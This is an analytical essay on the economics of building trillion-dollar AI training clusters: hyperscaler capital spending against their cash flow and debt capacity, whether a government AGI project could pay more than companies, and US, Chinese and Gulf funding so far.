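Better algorithms give labs the same choice between a cheaper model and a better one. Since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The best score kept rising after mid-2025, although the cost of the most expensive publicly known training run hardly changed. So labs can apparently make progress without spending much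 more on the final run, which weakens the claim that AGI will need a trillion-dollar one. But their total spending on computing kept multiplying over the same period.

Labs can also spread a training run over several sites. Epoch AI lists Fairwater Wisconsin under Microsoft AI WAN, a wide-area network that joins distant data centres. If Microsoft used Fairwater Wisconsin together with Fairwater Atlanta, which has 636 megawatts of server power, the two sites would have about 2.9 gigawatts in 2028 and a combined cost of roughly $110 billion. The price of the largest single site would then understate what a lab had to pay to train one model. OpenAI has also spread out its capacity, according to Epoch AI, by sending a planned expansion of Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts to other locations instead. Land and power are easier to find for several sites than for one, so clusters spread across sites could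 keep growing after single sites had slowed down.

The final training run may become a smaller share of labs' spending. If Anthropic's computing bill kept growing fourfold a year while the cost of its largest run grew threefold, the run's share of the bill would fall by a quarter every year. Labs would use new clusters mainly to run experiments and serve customers, and the size of those clusters would depend more on demand for AI products than on the computing required to train any one model. Labs could then spend a trillion dollars a year across dozens of sites without any single cluster costing that much.

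## How much private capital can carry

The companies best placed to pay for a trillion-dollar cluster have started to spend more than their businesses bring in. Until recently, the hyperscalers paid for nearly all their data centres out of operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in from its operations before it invests any. Free cash flow is what remains after capital expenditure. When it turns negative, a company has to use its savings, borrow or sell new shares, so the limit on private funding comes to depend on how much outside investors will supply and what they charge for it.

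### Spending overtakes cash flow

In June 2026 Epoch AI estimated when the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow. It fitted a constant growth rate to each measure, using quarterly figures from the companies' filings with the US securities regulator. The figures ran from the second quarter of 2023, just after the release of GPT-4, to the first quarter of 2026. Capital expenditure had grown about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. If both trends continued, the crossover would come around the third quarter of 2026.

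The date depends somewhat on the method. Starting the cash-flow trend in early 2022 instead of 2023 can move the crossing by a quarter either way, and adjusting for seasonal swings delays it by about a quarter, since Amazon collects much of its cash at the end of the year. Epoch counted only cash paid for property and equipment, which leaves out most of the cost of new finance leases, where a company pays little upfront but commits to years of payments. It also extended both trends without considering whether the new data centres would make cash flow grow faster.

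This forecast held up well for the group but was too slow for two of the companies. The table compares the dates on Epoch's trend with the third-quarter free cash flow that 董 reports and the 2026 spending plans that *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collected.

| Company | Spending overtakes cash flow, on Epoch's trend | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | Planned capex for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
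| Amazon | Mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | Early 2027 | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion | $170 billion |

The four companies together were about $26 billion short in the quarter. Oracle, the fifth company in Epoch's group, was already spending more than it brought in. Alphabet's free cash flow first turned negative in the second quarter, three quarters ahead of the trend, and Meta's turned negative a year ahead. The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter by Fitzgerald's count, 84% more than a year earlier, though that total includes some finance leases.

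The companies' own accounts support these figures. Alphabet's cash flow statement lists $42.3 billion of operating cash flow and $51.4 billion of capital expenditure (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Meta brought in $32.8 billion and spent $34.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026). In its results announcement, Amazon (2026) reported an outflow of $42.4 billion over the year to September, after an inflow of $14.8 billion the year before.

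Alphabet's quarter looks worse than its underlying position because the company paid a $5.2 billion European fine and put $3.2 billion into inventory, probably in large part for the AI chips it now sells to other companies. Without these payments, it would have come close to breaking even. The fine won't recur, but Alphabet might have to keep spending on inventory because a company that sells hardware has to pay for it before its customers do. Over the first nine months of 2026, Alphabet's operating cash flow was still 13% higher than a year earlier.

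All of these companies are also still profitable. Amazon's operating margin in the same quarter was the highest in its history. Profit differs from cash flow because a company pays for a server upfront but spreads the expense over the server's working life, about six years at Alphabet. FactSet (2026), a financial-data company, estimates that processors and servers will make up about 60% of the hyperscalers' capital expenditure in 2026, up from 43% in 2022. Chips need replacing much sooner than buildings, which last for decades, so a larger share of this spending will have to be repeated even if no company builds a larger cluster.

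One quarter's shortfall is also small compared with what the four companies earned earlier. Their combined free cash flow over the year to September was still $62 billion, down from $209 billion the year before. But most of that drop happened in a single quarter, and they plan to spend another $205 billion to $225 billion in the last three months of 2026.

### Money from outside

Econbrowser's *Pecking Order and AI Capex Spending* (2026), a post by the economist Menzie Chinn, applies an older theory of investment to the hyperscalers' shift from their own cash to outside funding. A company's own cash is its cheapest source of funds. Once that runs out, it must turn to lenders and shareholders, and each further dollar costs more than the last. While the hyperscalers paid for everything themselves, interest rates hardly affected what they built. Now a rise in the rate on their bonds should reduce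 it. On this account, private funding gets more expensive until some of the planned clusters are no longer worth building, rather than stopping at a particular sum.

The five hyperscalers have shifted quickly to outside money. They sold about $121 billion of bonds in 2025, three times as much as in 2020 (Gerut, 2026, *Google, Meta and the AI ‘hyperscalers’ are on a $1 trillion borrowing*). FactSet calculates that new debt rose from 9% of their capital expenditure in the 2024 financial year to 32% in the year to mid-2026. Their spending in that latter year was about $490 billion, so they took on nearly $160 billion of new debt. Their total debt had reached about $700 billion.

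AI companies have also sold shares. In June 2026 Alphabet announced a sale of $84.75 billion, the largest by any company already on the stock market. Only $44.75 billion was for general purposes such as AI investment, including $10 billion from the investment company Berkshire Hathaway. Alphabet is selling the remaining $40 billion gradually, mostly to cover the tax due when employees receive shares. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $86 billion that month in its first sale to the public. With Anthropic's sale in November, the three total about $250 billion.

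The amount investors could supply is harder to estimate. Taxable bond funds took in nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025, and foreign investors bought about $304 billion of American corporate bonds, according to figures Gerut takes from the asset manager Breckinridge. Wall Street's forecasts for AI-related bond sales in 2026 ran from $100 billion to $300 billion, and the top of that range would be a large share of the new money. But investors can also sell other bonds to make room, and some would presumably buy more AI-related bonds at a higher interest rate. The investment chief of North Carolina's $143 billion pension system told Gerut that the system owned fewer of these bonds than its benchmark would suggest, because they paid so little more than safer ones.

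Oracle's year is the best example of how the price of borrowing can change. In February investors placed a record $129 billion of orders for its $25 billion bond. In July the rating agency S&P cut Oracle to one step above junk. GlobalCapital's *Bond market could define AI's winners and losers* reports that insuring Oracle's debt against default then cost about 2% of the sum insured per year, up from 0.38% a year earlier. For Alphabet, Amazon and Meta the cost was between 0.57% and 0.78%. Oracle had four times as much debt as cash, whereas the other three had more cash than debt. Oracle still plans to raise about $40 billion in its current financial year, so the downgrade made raising money more expensive but didn't prevent it.

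SpaceX had a similar experience. Ten days after its share sale, it asked bond investors for $20 billion, received $90 billion of orders and borrowed $25 billion. Within a month, its longest bonds had lost about a tenth of their value. GlobalCapital doubts that a general fall in long-term government bonds explains this, because Amazon's long bonds lost only about 2%. Even Amazon's bonds drew less demand, with orders falling from 3.2 times the amount on offer in March to 2.5 times in July.

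Bonds are only part of what these companies owe. FactSet puts their lease-related commitments that don't yet count as debt at about $820 billion. Alphabet's commitments exceed its debt. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, $130.5 billion of leases that have not started, and $98.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment. Customers, in turn, have committed to pay Alphabet $567.7 billion. Because Anthropic's landlords borrow partly on Google's credit, the guarantees already use some of the capacity to back such loans.

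### Forecasts for 2027 and after

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta have indicated that they will keep investing heavily in 2027, though none has published a figure. Fitzgerald thinks the four largest spenders will probably spend a combined trillion dollars, and 董 cites an industry expectation of $1.3 trillion. A trillion would be about 37% more than the four plan to spend in 2026. That would be much slower growth than this year's, but still faster than the 23% growth Epoch found in cash flow, so the gap would widen.

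*Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Alphabet alone is expected to spend $300 billion on capital expenditure in 2027. The company would need about $130 billion from other sources if its operating cash flow stayed at the third quarter's rate, or about $90 billion if cash flow grew 23%.

Meta may need more relative to its size. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips 2026) reports that the company has $82 billion of cash and securities. To meet its 2026 plan, Meta has to spend $49 billion to $59 billion in the last quarter, which is $16 billion to $26 billion more than it brought in during the third. Shortfalls of that size would use up its savings in three to five quarters, although revenue should be higher at the end of the year. According to EconoTimes, Meta's advisers said in an October filing that managers had told them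 about three scenarios shown to the board in May, which pointed to a need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years. Meta has not committed to raising that much, but its board has approved a new class of non-voting shares, which would let it raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control.

According to 董, S&P expects free cash flow for six companies, the usual five and SpaceX, to be negative in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029. A projection reproduced by Econbrowser shows free cash flow rising from 2028. It could recover because AI revenue catches up with spending, as people who expect private money to keep pace believe, or because the companies stop increasing their spending, in which case the largest clusters would probably grow more slowly too.

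Amazon expects sales at its cloud business, now running at $184 billion a year, to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would bring them to about $360 billion. At the current profit margin of 39%, the business would then earn roughly $68 billion a year more, enough to cover the past year's outflow with some left over. But Amazon also plans to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and depreciation on the new machines will reduce the margin.

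### A trillion-dollar cluster at Alphabet

Suppose Alphabet built Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster over three years and invested in nothing else. Its operating cash flow in the third quarter was about $42 billion, or $169 billion a year. If that stayed flat, the company would have $507 billion over the three years and would need to raise about $490 billion more. If cash flow began at $169 billion and grew 23% a year, it would need to raise about $370 billion.

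Lenders would compare the debt with earnings. A common measure divides net debt (debt minus cash) by a year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Alphabet's third-quarter operating profit plus depreciation, annualized, is about $196 billion. In July it had $179 billion of debt and $199 billion of cash, according to a count in GlobalCapital, so it started with about $20 billion more cash than debt. The table assumes that it borrows everything it needs and that earnings grow as fast as cash flow.

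| Yearly growth of cash flow | Cash flow over three years | Left to raise | Net debt as a multiple of final-year earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $507 billion | $490 billion | 2.4 |
| 13%, as in the first nine months of 2026 | $576 billion | $420 billion | 1.6 |
| 23%, the trend for the five hyperscalers | $633 billion | $370 billion | 1.2 |

According to FactSet, the four stronger hyperscalers would typically risk a downgrade at 1.0 to 1.5. Alphabet could therefore borrow for the cluster and perhaps keep a high rating if its cash flow grew at the group's trend, but not if its cash flow stayed flat. Interest on $490 billion of debt would be about $25 billion a year at 5%, roughly the rate these companies' bonds paid in March.

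The sums are large for the bond market, too. Alphabet would have to borrow between two and nearly three times its existing debt, or $120 billion to $165 billion a year for three years. The low end is about what all five hyperscalers sold in bonds in 2025, and the high end is a third more. American shale companies borrowed $350 billion for their drilling boom, which ended in hundreds of bankruptcies. Yet Alphabet is already raising money at nearly the high-end pace. In the third quarter it sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of shares, and three years at that rate would bring in $493 billion.

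The least realistic assumption is that Alphabet invests in nothing else, because it needs data centres for its search engine, YouTube and its cloud customers. If it continued to spend $100 billion a year on these, half its current total, it would have to raise $670 billion to $790 billion. But a trillion dollars over three years is $333 billion a year, about a tenth more than the $300 billion that Alphabet may spend in 2027 anyway. Alphabet's spending is spread across many sites and purposes, so to build the cluster it would mainly have to concentrate that money in one project.

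By the same arithmetic, Alphabet could spend roughly $820 billion on a cluster over three years with flat cash flow, or $1.1 trillion with 23% growth. This assumes it used all its operating cash flow and borrowed until net debt reached 1.5 times earnings. Counting future leases as debt, as the asset manager Nuveen does, would lower both figures by about $130 billion. Selling shares would raise them. A company can also borrow past the level that triggers a downgrade, as Oracle did, if it is willing to pay more interest.

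Colossus 2 costs about $47 billion. If the price of the largest cluster grew 2.4-fold a year from there and Alphabet's limit of $1.1 trillion grew 23% a year, the price would reach the limit in a little under five years, in 2031, at nearly $3 trillion. If the price grew only 1.5-fold a year, as construction plans suggest, it would take about sixteen years. The growth rate matters far more than the exact limit. Keeping half of the cash flow for other uses would bring the 2031 date forward by only about six months.

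These dates are for a single cluster, and a company could run short of money for its whole building programme much sooner. Its largest cluster could still grow. Colossus 2 costs less than a quarter of what Amazon plans to spend in 2026, so a hyperscaler under pressure could cancel several ordinary data centres and still build a bigger training cluster. Whether it would depends on how much it expects the training cluster to earn, since the ordinary data centres have paying customers.

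### Signs that the limit is near

Higher borrowing costs for Oracle are weak evidence of a general limit, because lenders may prefer to finance its rivals. The evidence would be stronger if Alphabet, Amazon or Meta had to pay much higher rates or failed to sell a bond. Cuts in spending plans would also be evidence if the company made them because it lacked money, not because a building was late. The argument that cost will force a government project requires even stronger evidence, namely a cluster that a financially strong company wants to build but can't finance at any price its revenue could cover.

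The stock market's reaction in October 2026 looked like a warning about the limits of private capital. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day, the worst drop in its history, and lost about $500 billion in value (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Alphabet would have to raise roughly that much for the trillion-dollar cluster if its cash flow stayed flat. Amazon and Meta each fell about 7%. Microsoft, the only one of the four with positive free cash flow, rose about 4%.

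The companies differed in their results as well as their free cash flow. Microsoft's sales and profits beat analysts' estimates, while Alphabet's and Amazon's fell short. Revenue from Google's search engine grew 12% when analysts expected 15%, and some investors fear that AI is taking its users. Demand was strong, so Luke Lango, an independent analyst whom Gerut quotes, blamed a "how do we pay for it" problem with Alphabet's investment. Meta is the clearer case because its revenue and adjusted earnings beat the estimates, but its shares still fell after it raised the bottom of its spending range and declined to give a figure for 2027.

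When a company's share price falls, it keeps the cash it has but must sell a larger part of itself to raise the same amount. Chittum's figures imply that Alphabet was still worth about $3.3 trillion after the fall, so it could repeat the $44.75 billion part of its June sale by issuing shares worth a little over 1% of the company. Raising $490 billion that way would take about 15%, which existing shareholders would find much harder to accept.

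So far the companies have not changed course. Amazon told analysts, "We can fund this plan." Microsoft did lower its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion, but it did so because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. The October results are therefore stronger evidence of shareholders wanting a higher return than of the money having run out.

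Smaller builders may reach their limit first. At the end of June, CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, had $35.6 billion of debt repayments scheduled, and its net interest bill for the first half of 2026 was more than double that of a year earlier. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told CNBC in October that "the demand of the capital is much greater than the availability of the capital." He is well placed to know because his customers need that capital to buy his chips, but he also gains if investors supply more of it. If companies like CoreWeave had to stop building, Alphabet or Microsoft could take over their customers and chip orders, and the largest clusters might keep growing with fewer owners.

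## Whether a state could pay more

A shortage of private money would bring in the state only if the state could afford what companies could not. As a share of the economy, American technology companies already spend more on data centres than the government spent on either the Manhattan Project or the Moon landings. These are often the projects people have in mind when they assume that the state could pay more.

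### Past national projects and today's capex

| Spending in one year | Share of US GDP | Equivalent today |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project at its peak | 0.4% | $122 billion |
| Apollo programme alone, at its peak | 0.4% | $122 billion |
| All of NASA at the peak of Apollo | 0.8% | $244 billion |
| Capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft in 2026 | 2.3% | $720–740 billion |

Epoch AI calculated the dollar amounts for the past programmes in July 2025, and they would be about 5% higher now. The last row assumes a GDP of $31.9 trillion, which follows from the debt projections in the Congressional Budget Office's summary *By the Numbers* (2026).

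Aschenbrenner puts Apollo at 0.4% of GDP in *Situational Awareness*, half of Epoch's figure, because he counts only the Moon programme and Epoch counts all of NASA. His number matches the Congressional Research Service's figure in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. In 1966, the peak year, Apollo received $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion. If $3.0 billion was 0.4% of GDP, NASA as a whole received about 0.6%, so Epoch's 0.8% may be somewhat high.

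The companies' 2.3% of GDP overstates their lead, because they spend some of the money abroad and some on things other than AI. At Amazon, the cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion spent in the third quarter, according to Fitzgerald, or 65%. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. If all of Amazon's cloud spending counts as AI, the other three companies spend the same share on it, and 72% of the four companies' AI spending stays in the country, that spending comes to about $340 billion, or 1.1% of GDP. This is still a larger share than NASA received, even on the higher estimate.

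The gap looks even wider in total spending. In 2008 dollars, the Manhattan Project cost $22 billion over five years and Apollo cost $98 billion over fourteen. Consumer prices have since risen by about half, so together they cost roughly $180 billion in today's dollars. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

### Epoch's model of a national project

In July 2025, Epoch AI asked how large a training run a US government project could achieve by the end of 2027 if it pooled the private sector's chips and spent the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo. Epoch AI assumed political support and ample investment, so the study tested whether chips and electricity would be available, not whether Congress would fund the project.

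Epoch estimated the computing power in two ways. The first started from a budget of $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% spent on hardware. A dollar spent on H100 chips bought about 22 billion operations (single additions or multiplications) per second, and Epoch expected this to improve by 30% a year. It assumed that the chips would run for 100 days at 40% of their top speed, using low-precision arithmetic that doubles that speed. This gave a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

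The second method started from Nvidia's sales. Epoch valued the AI hardware already in the United States at $99 billion and projected that American buyers would add about $230 billion a year. Together these would be equivalent to 27 million H100s, which Epoch calculated could perform 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Its headline figure, 2 × 10²⁹, lies between the two methods' results. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at standard precision, so under the first method's assumptions about speed, 27 million of them would perform a little under 2 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days.

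A run of that size would be about 500 times as large as the largest known when Epoch wrote, and 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. An earlier Epoch study considered growth to a similar size by the end of the decade, so a national project would reach that size about two years sooner.

Epoch calculated that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and Epoch thought the government could direct enough of that capacity to the project. New plants would cost only about $8 billion.

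The power estimate now looks too low. It allows about 270 watts for each H100's worth of computing, whereas the Abilene site uses about 810 watts for its servers alone. Meta's Hyperion, the most efficient of the large sites due by early 2028, will probably use about 390. At those rates, the project would need 10 to 22 gigawatts, more than all the new gas capacity planned for 2027. Epoch lists the 40% utilisation rate among the estimate's assumptions. If Epoch reduced the electricity by the same factor, that would explain much of the gap, but it would understate the power needed, because a chip that achieves 40% of its top speed still draws most of its full power.

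### Pooling chips instead of buying more

The project's $244 billion a year was close to the $230 billion that American buyers were expected to spend on hardware anyway. The government would therefore have added few chips to those already expected. Most of the gain would have come from putting the chips under one organisation and using them to train one model.

Epoch says in a note to the study that consolidation would multiply the computing power of the largest project four- to fivefold, even if the project couldn't speed up power construction and gave its largest run the same share of its chips as before. Training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, so pooling accounts for roughly one of the two years. Much of the other year presumably comes from devoting nearly all the chips to a single run for 100 days. Labs don't do this. In 2024, OpenAI's final training runs used only about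 a tenth of its research computing.

Later figures suggest a slightly smaller gain. According to Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, and the five leading American labs together were using 6.1 million. Combining the five labs' computing would have given a project 3.5 times as much as OpenAI had.

A government could also take chips from outside the labs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that the five American hyperscalers own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, or at least 14 million H100 equivalents, about eight times what OpenAI used. But many of those chips are used to serve cloud customers or select advertisements, and the income helps pay for new data centres. OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 to serve customers. If the project took that half too, pooling would no longer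 be cheap, because the state would have to replace the lost revenue or let the landlords go unpaid.

Pooling also works only once. When the project has all the chips, it can grow only as fast as factories supply new ones.

Private spending has since passed the $244 billion budget in Epoch's model. The four companies' capex for 2026 is three times that amount and nearly three times what they spent two years earlier, according to Chang (2026) in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*.

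The United States probably already has more AI computing power than the 27 million H100 equivalents in Epoch AI's model, a year ahead of the model's schedule, and companies paid for almost all of it. Epoch estimates that suppliers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, roughly 13 million of them in that year. If sales in 2026 were 2.5 times as high, the total would now be a little over 50 million, and a 72% US share would be nearly 40 million.

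Yet the largest publicly known training run as of July 2026, Grok 4's, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. The run in the model is 400 times larger. Labs have probably trained larger models than Grok 4 without publishing the details, but hardly 400 times larger. The gap exists mostly because the chips are divided among many owners, who use them for many purposes. A government that wanted a run as large as the model's today would gain more from its power to reassign chips than from an Apollo-sized budget.

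### What states can do that companies can't

Governments have borrowed far more than 0.8% of GDP when they thought they had to. According to *Situational Awareness*, the United States borrowed over 20% of its GDP during the First World War and over 60% during the Second, when Britain and Japan each borrowed more than 100% of theirs. At today's American GDP, 60% would be about $19 trillion, and the 10% that Congress appropriated in the pandemic would be about $3.2 trillion. Alphabet, by comparison, could put perhaps $1.1 trillion into a cluster.

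A government can also borrow more cheaply than a company, but the saving may be a small share of a cluster's cost. In Anthropic's first chip deal, the best-protected lenders charged one percentage point more than the US Treasury pays. On a trillion-dollar cluster, one point is $10 billion a year, less than 5% of the cluster's yearly cost of about $225 billion. The government's advantage would be larger over a weak borrower that pays 8% or 9%.

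A state also doesn't have to make a profit, which could matter more. Investors have to believe that a cluster will earn back its price, whereas a government can buy one for a purpose that earns nothing. The Congressional Research Service notes that the government was the customer for the atomic bomb and the Moon rocket.

The same study describes a programme that fits the cost argument much better. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, the US government set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support large energy projects that industry considered too uncertain to back. President Carter had called the energy crisis the greatest challenge the country would face, apart from preventing war. Even so, federal spending on energy research peaked at 0.1% of GDP, a quarter of the Manhattan Project's share. The corporation closed in 1986, after energy prices had fallen and it had lost the Reagan administration's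 support.

This is only one case, and ordinary oil was a cheap substitute for synthetic fuel. But it suggests that Congress doesn't pay on a wartime scale merely because companies won't. The study also contrasts the clear goals of the two famous projects, building a bomb and landing on the Moon, with those of an energy programme that was supposed to be clean, secure and profitable at once. The goal of building AGI is probably somewhere in between, since people disagree about what would count as success.

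The government also has legal powers over electricity. Epoch points out that the Defense Production Act would let officials put a project's generator orders ahead of everyone else's and requisition electricity from existing plants. Officials invoked the act more than 100 times during the pandemic. In Epoch's example, the government expands the planned power supply at Abilene, Texas, or Homer City, Pennsylvania, to 7.4 gigawatts. This would take about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's. A 2.2-gigawatt nuclear plant is 128 miles from Abilene.

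If the run needs 22 gigawatts, the shares rise to about 12% in Texas and 36% in Pennsylvania. Texas could perhaps manage that in an emergency. In Pennsylvania, the government would almost certainly have to spread the training over several sites.

### Ordinary budgets and emergencies

The United States is already borrowing heavily without a war or a recession. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the government spent $7.40 trillion and took in $5.40 trillion, according to Reuters' *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). Servicing the debt cost $1.36 trillion. *US starts 2027 fiscal year with record October budget deficit* (Lawder, 2026) puts the deficit at 6.2% of GDP, more than twice the Treasury secretary's goal of 3%. The 50-year average was 3.8%, according to the Congressional Budget Office.

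If Congress paid for a trillion-dollar cluster over three years, it would spend $333 billion a year, or about 1% of GDP. Borrowing all of it would raise the deficit to about 7.2% of GDP. Investors would probably lend the money, since they financed a deficit of $2.77 trillion in fiscal 2021, but they might want higher interest rates. Harring (2026), in *U.S. budget deficit swells to almost $2 trillion for fiscal 2026*, reports that worries about debt had helped push the yields on 10-year and 30-year Treasury bonds to their highest in 24 years.

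Finding the money inside the existing budget would be much harder. A sum of $333 billion is a third of the $996 billion CBO projected for all non-defence programmes that Congress funds annually. It is also about 1.8 times total federal research and development funding for 2025, which the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics puts at $189 billion. The administration proposed cutting that to $154 billion for 2026.

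All federal investment, from roads to laboratories, came to 2% of GDP in 2018 and had stayed near that level for most of the previous 25 years, according to CBO's *Federal Investment* (2019). At today's GDP, 2% would be about $640 billion, less than the four hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026.

Congress also couldn't fund the cluster quietly, as it did the bomb. The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion, against a first estimate of about $148 million. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service calls essentially a "blank check", although they knew almost nothing about the work. The project took 1% of federal spending in its peak year. The same share today is $74 billion, enough for two one-gigawatt data centres, which outsiders could see in satellite images.

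A guarantee would be easier to fit into an ordinary budget, because federal accounting records the loss officials expect on a guarantee, not the whole debt. If the government replaced suppliers as guarantor for a trillion-dollar cluster, it might have to guarantee about $690 billion of debt. If officials expected to lose 10% of that, the government would budget $69 billion. Taxpayers could still lose far more in a slump that hit every lab at once.

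Emergency spending would buy little time for its size. If cluster prices grow 2.4-fold a year, a company like Alphabet would reach its limit in 2031, at nearly $3 trillion. The state's limit grows more slowly because it depends on the whole economy. The table assumes that nominal GDP grows 4% a year and that the government spends the entire sum on one cluster.

| What the government spends | At 2026 GDP | Extra growth after companies stop |
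|---|---|---|
| NASA's peak share of GDP for three years | $770 billion | None |
| 10% of GDP, as in the pandemic | $3.2 trillion | About 4 months |
| 60% of GDP, as in the Second World War | $19 trillion | About 2½ years |

An Apollo-sized budget would add nothing, since a single company could already pay more. Even pandemic-scale spending would extend the growth in training spending by only a few months. The state would have more of an advantage if companies reached their limit sooner, for instance because investors lost confidence in AI while a cluster still cost a few hundred billion dollars. The government could afford that much without an emergency.

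The kind of emergency matters too. Epoch notes that a war over Taiwan might start a national project and also cut off Nvidia's chips, most of which come from factories on the island. Congress might then approve trillions of dollars for chips but be unable to get them.

### China and the Gulf states

China and the Gulf have no private AI investors on the American scale, so if a shortage of private capital leads governments to fund AI, we should see it there first. State money does play a larger part in both, but neither has used it to build a cluster larger than America's.

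The Chinese state finances much of the AI industry's foundation. A national programme called Eastern Data, Western Computing steers new data centres towards provinces with cheap energy and sets targets for the country's computing capacity. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China had 14 national supercomputing centres and 633 large data centres in 2023, a year into the programme. In 2024 the finance ministry, state banks and other public investors put 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion) into the third round of a national fund for the chip industry. The big technology companies also invest independently. Alibaba, for example, said in 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

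Computing power cost more at Huawei's data centre at Horinger than at two American sites, Abilene and Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Huawei owns the chips and the site cost $6.4 billion, though how much of this came from state loans or subsidies can't be determined from ownership alone. The site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, so each H100 equivalent cost about $79,000, compared with about $31,000 at Abilene, and uses more than twice as much electricity. Matching the 1.5 million H100 equivalents at Colossus 2 would cost about $120 billion at Horinger's price, compared with $47 billion for Colossus 2 itself.

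Beijing could probably raise $120 billion. China has invested more than 40% of its GDP every year for two decades, according to *Situational Awareness*, though most of that investment had nothing to do with AI. The chips would be harder to get. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output. Three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. American export controls therefore limit China's largest clusters more than its budget does, and more state money wouldn't remove that limit soon.

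The Gulf states have the opposite problem, with plenty of capital but few large technology companies. Their governments invest oil wealth through state funds and the companies those funds own. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns Humain, an AI company launched in 2025 to build data centres and models. In Abu Dhabi, the state fund Mubadala and G42 set up MGX, an investment company that helps pay for clusters in the United States as one of the first four shareholders in OpenAI's Stargate venture.

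G42's Stargate site in the Emirates is the best example of what this approach can build. If it reaches 2 million H100 equivalents in January 2028, as Epoch expects, it would cost roughly $30 billion to $38 billion at the prices of the American sites due that year. That is 6–8% of the Emirates' annual output, spread over several years. Relative to the size of its economy, the country would be investing more than the American hyperscalers are.

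The site still depends on American companies and officials. Nvidia needs export licences to deliver the chips, and OpenAI will pay to use them. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that Gulf rulers were offering giant clusters to get "a seat at the AGI-table". So far their money has mostly gone into shares in AI companies and data centres rented to those companies, and the labs still decide what to train.

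## What the US government has done so far

Gulf governments help pay for clusters and leave the training to the labs. In the US, by contrast, companies have paid for the largest clusters themselves, while federal officials have tried to control who can use the models and have talked about getting the public a share of the profits. The table lists the main actions and proposals since August 2025.

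| Date | Action or proposal | Form | Main motive | New money for clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | The government takes 9.9% of Intel | Equity stake | Domestic chip production, then profit | None |
| October 2025 | OpenAI asks for a tax credit for data centres | Tax relief | Paying for clusters | Yes, if Congress agreed |
| November 2025 | OpenAI's finance chief suggests a federal backstop | Guarantee | Paying for clusters | None, because the White House refused |
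| Early 2026 | The Pentagon threatens Anthropic with the Defense Production Act | Compulsory contract | Control | None |
| June 2026 | Trump restricts foreign access to Anthropic's best models | Legal order | Control | None |
| June 2026 | Senator Sanders proposes taking half of the big AI companies | Controlling stake | Sharing profits, and control | None |
| July 2026 | OpenAI offers the government 5% of its shares | Equity stake | Sharing profits | None |
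| September 2026 | AI companies sign an accord with the White House | Voluntary commitments | Control | None |
| Autumn 2026 | Campaigners and writers argue about a possible bailout | Loans, guarantees or stakes | Preventing a crash | Only after a crash |

### OpenAI's requests for public money

OpenAI has come closest to asking the US government to help pay for clusters. In a letter to the White House on 27 October 2025, its head of global affairs proposed extending a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, servers and electrical equipment (Lehane, 2025). Lehane argued that this would lower the cost of capital and attract private investment. The credit is worth 35%, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025).

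A 35% credit would be far more generous than the sales-tax exemptions most states already offer. OpenAI expected its first six Stargate sites to take more than $400 billion of investment over three years. If all of it qualified, the credit would be worth $140 billion. Companies could also afford clusters costing about one and a half times as much. If cluster prices grow 2.4-fold a year and the most companies can spend grows 23% a year, the credit would delay the date when they can no longer afford the clusters by about eight months. The companies would still pay most of the bill and decide what to train, so this wouldn't be a government AGI project.

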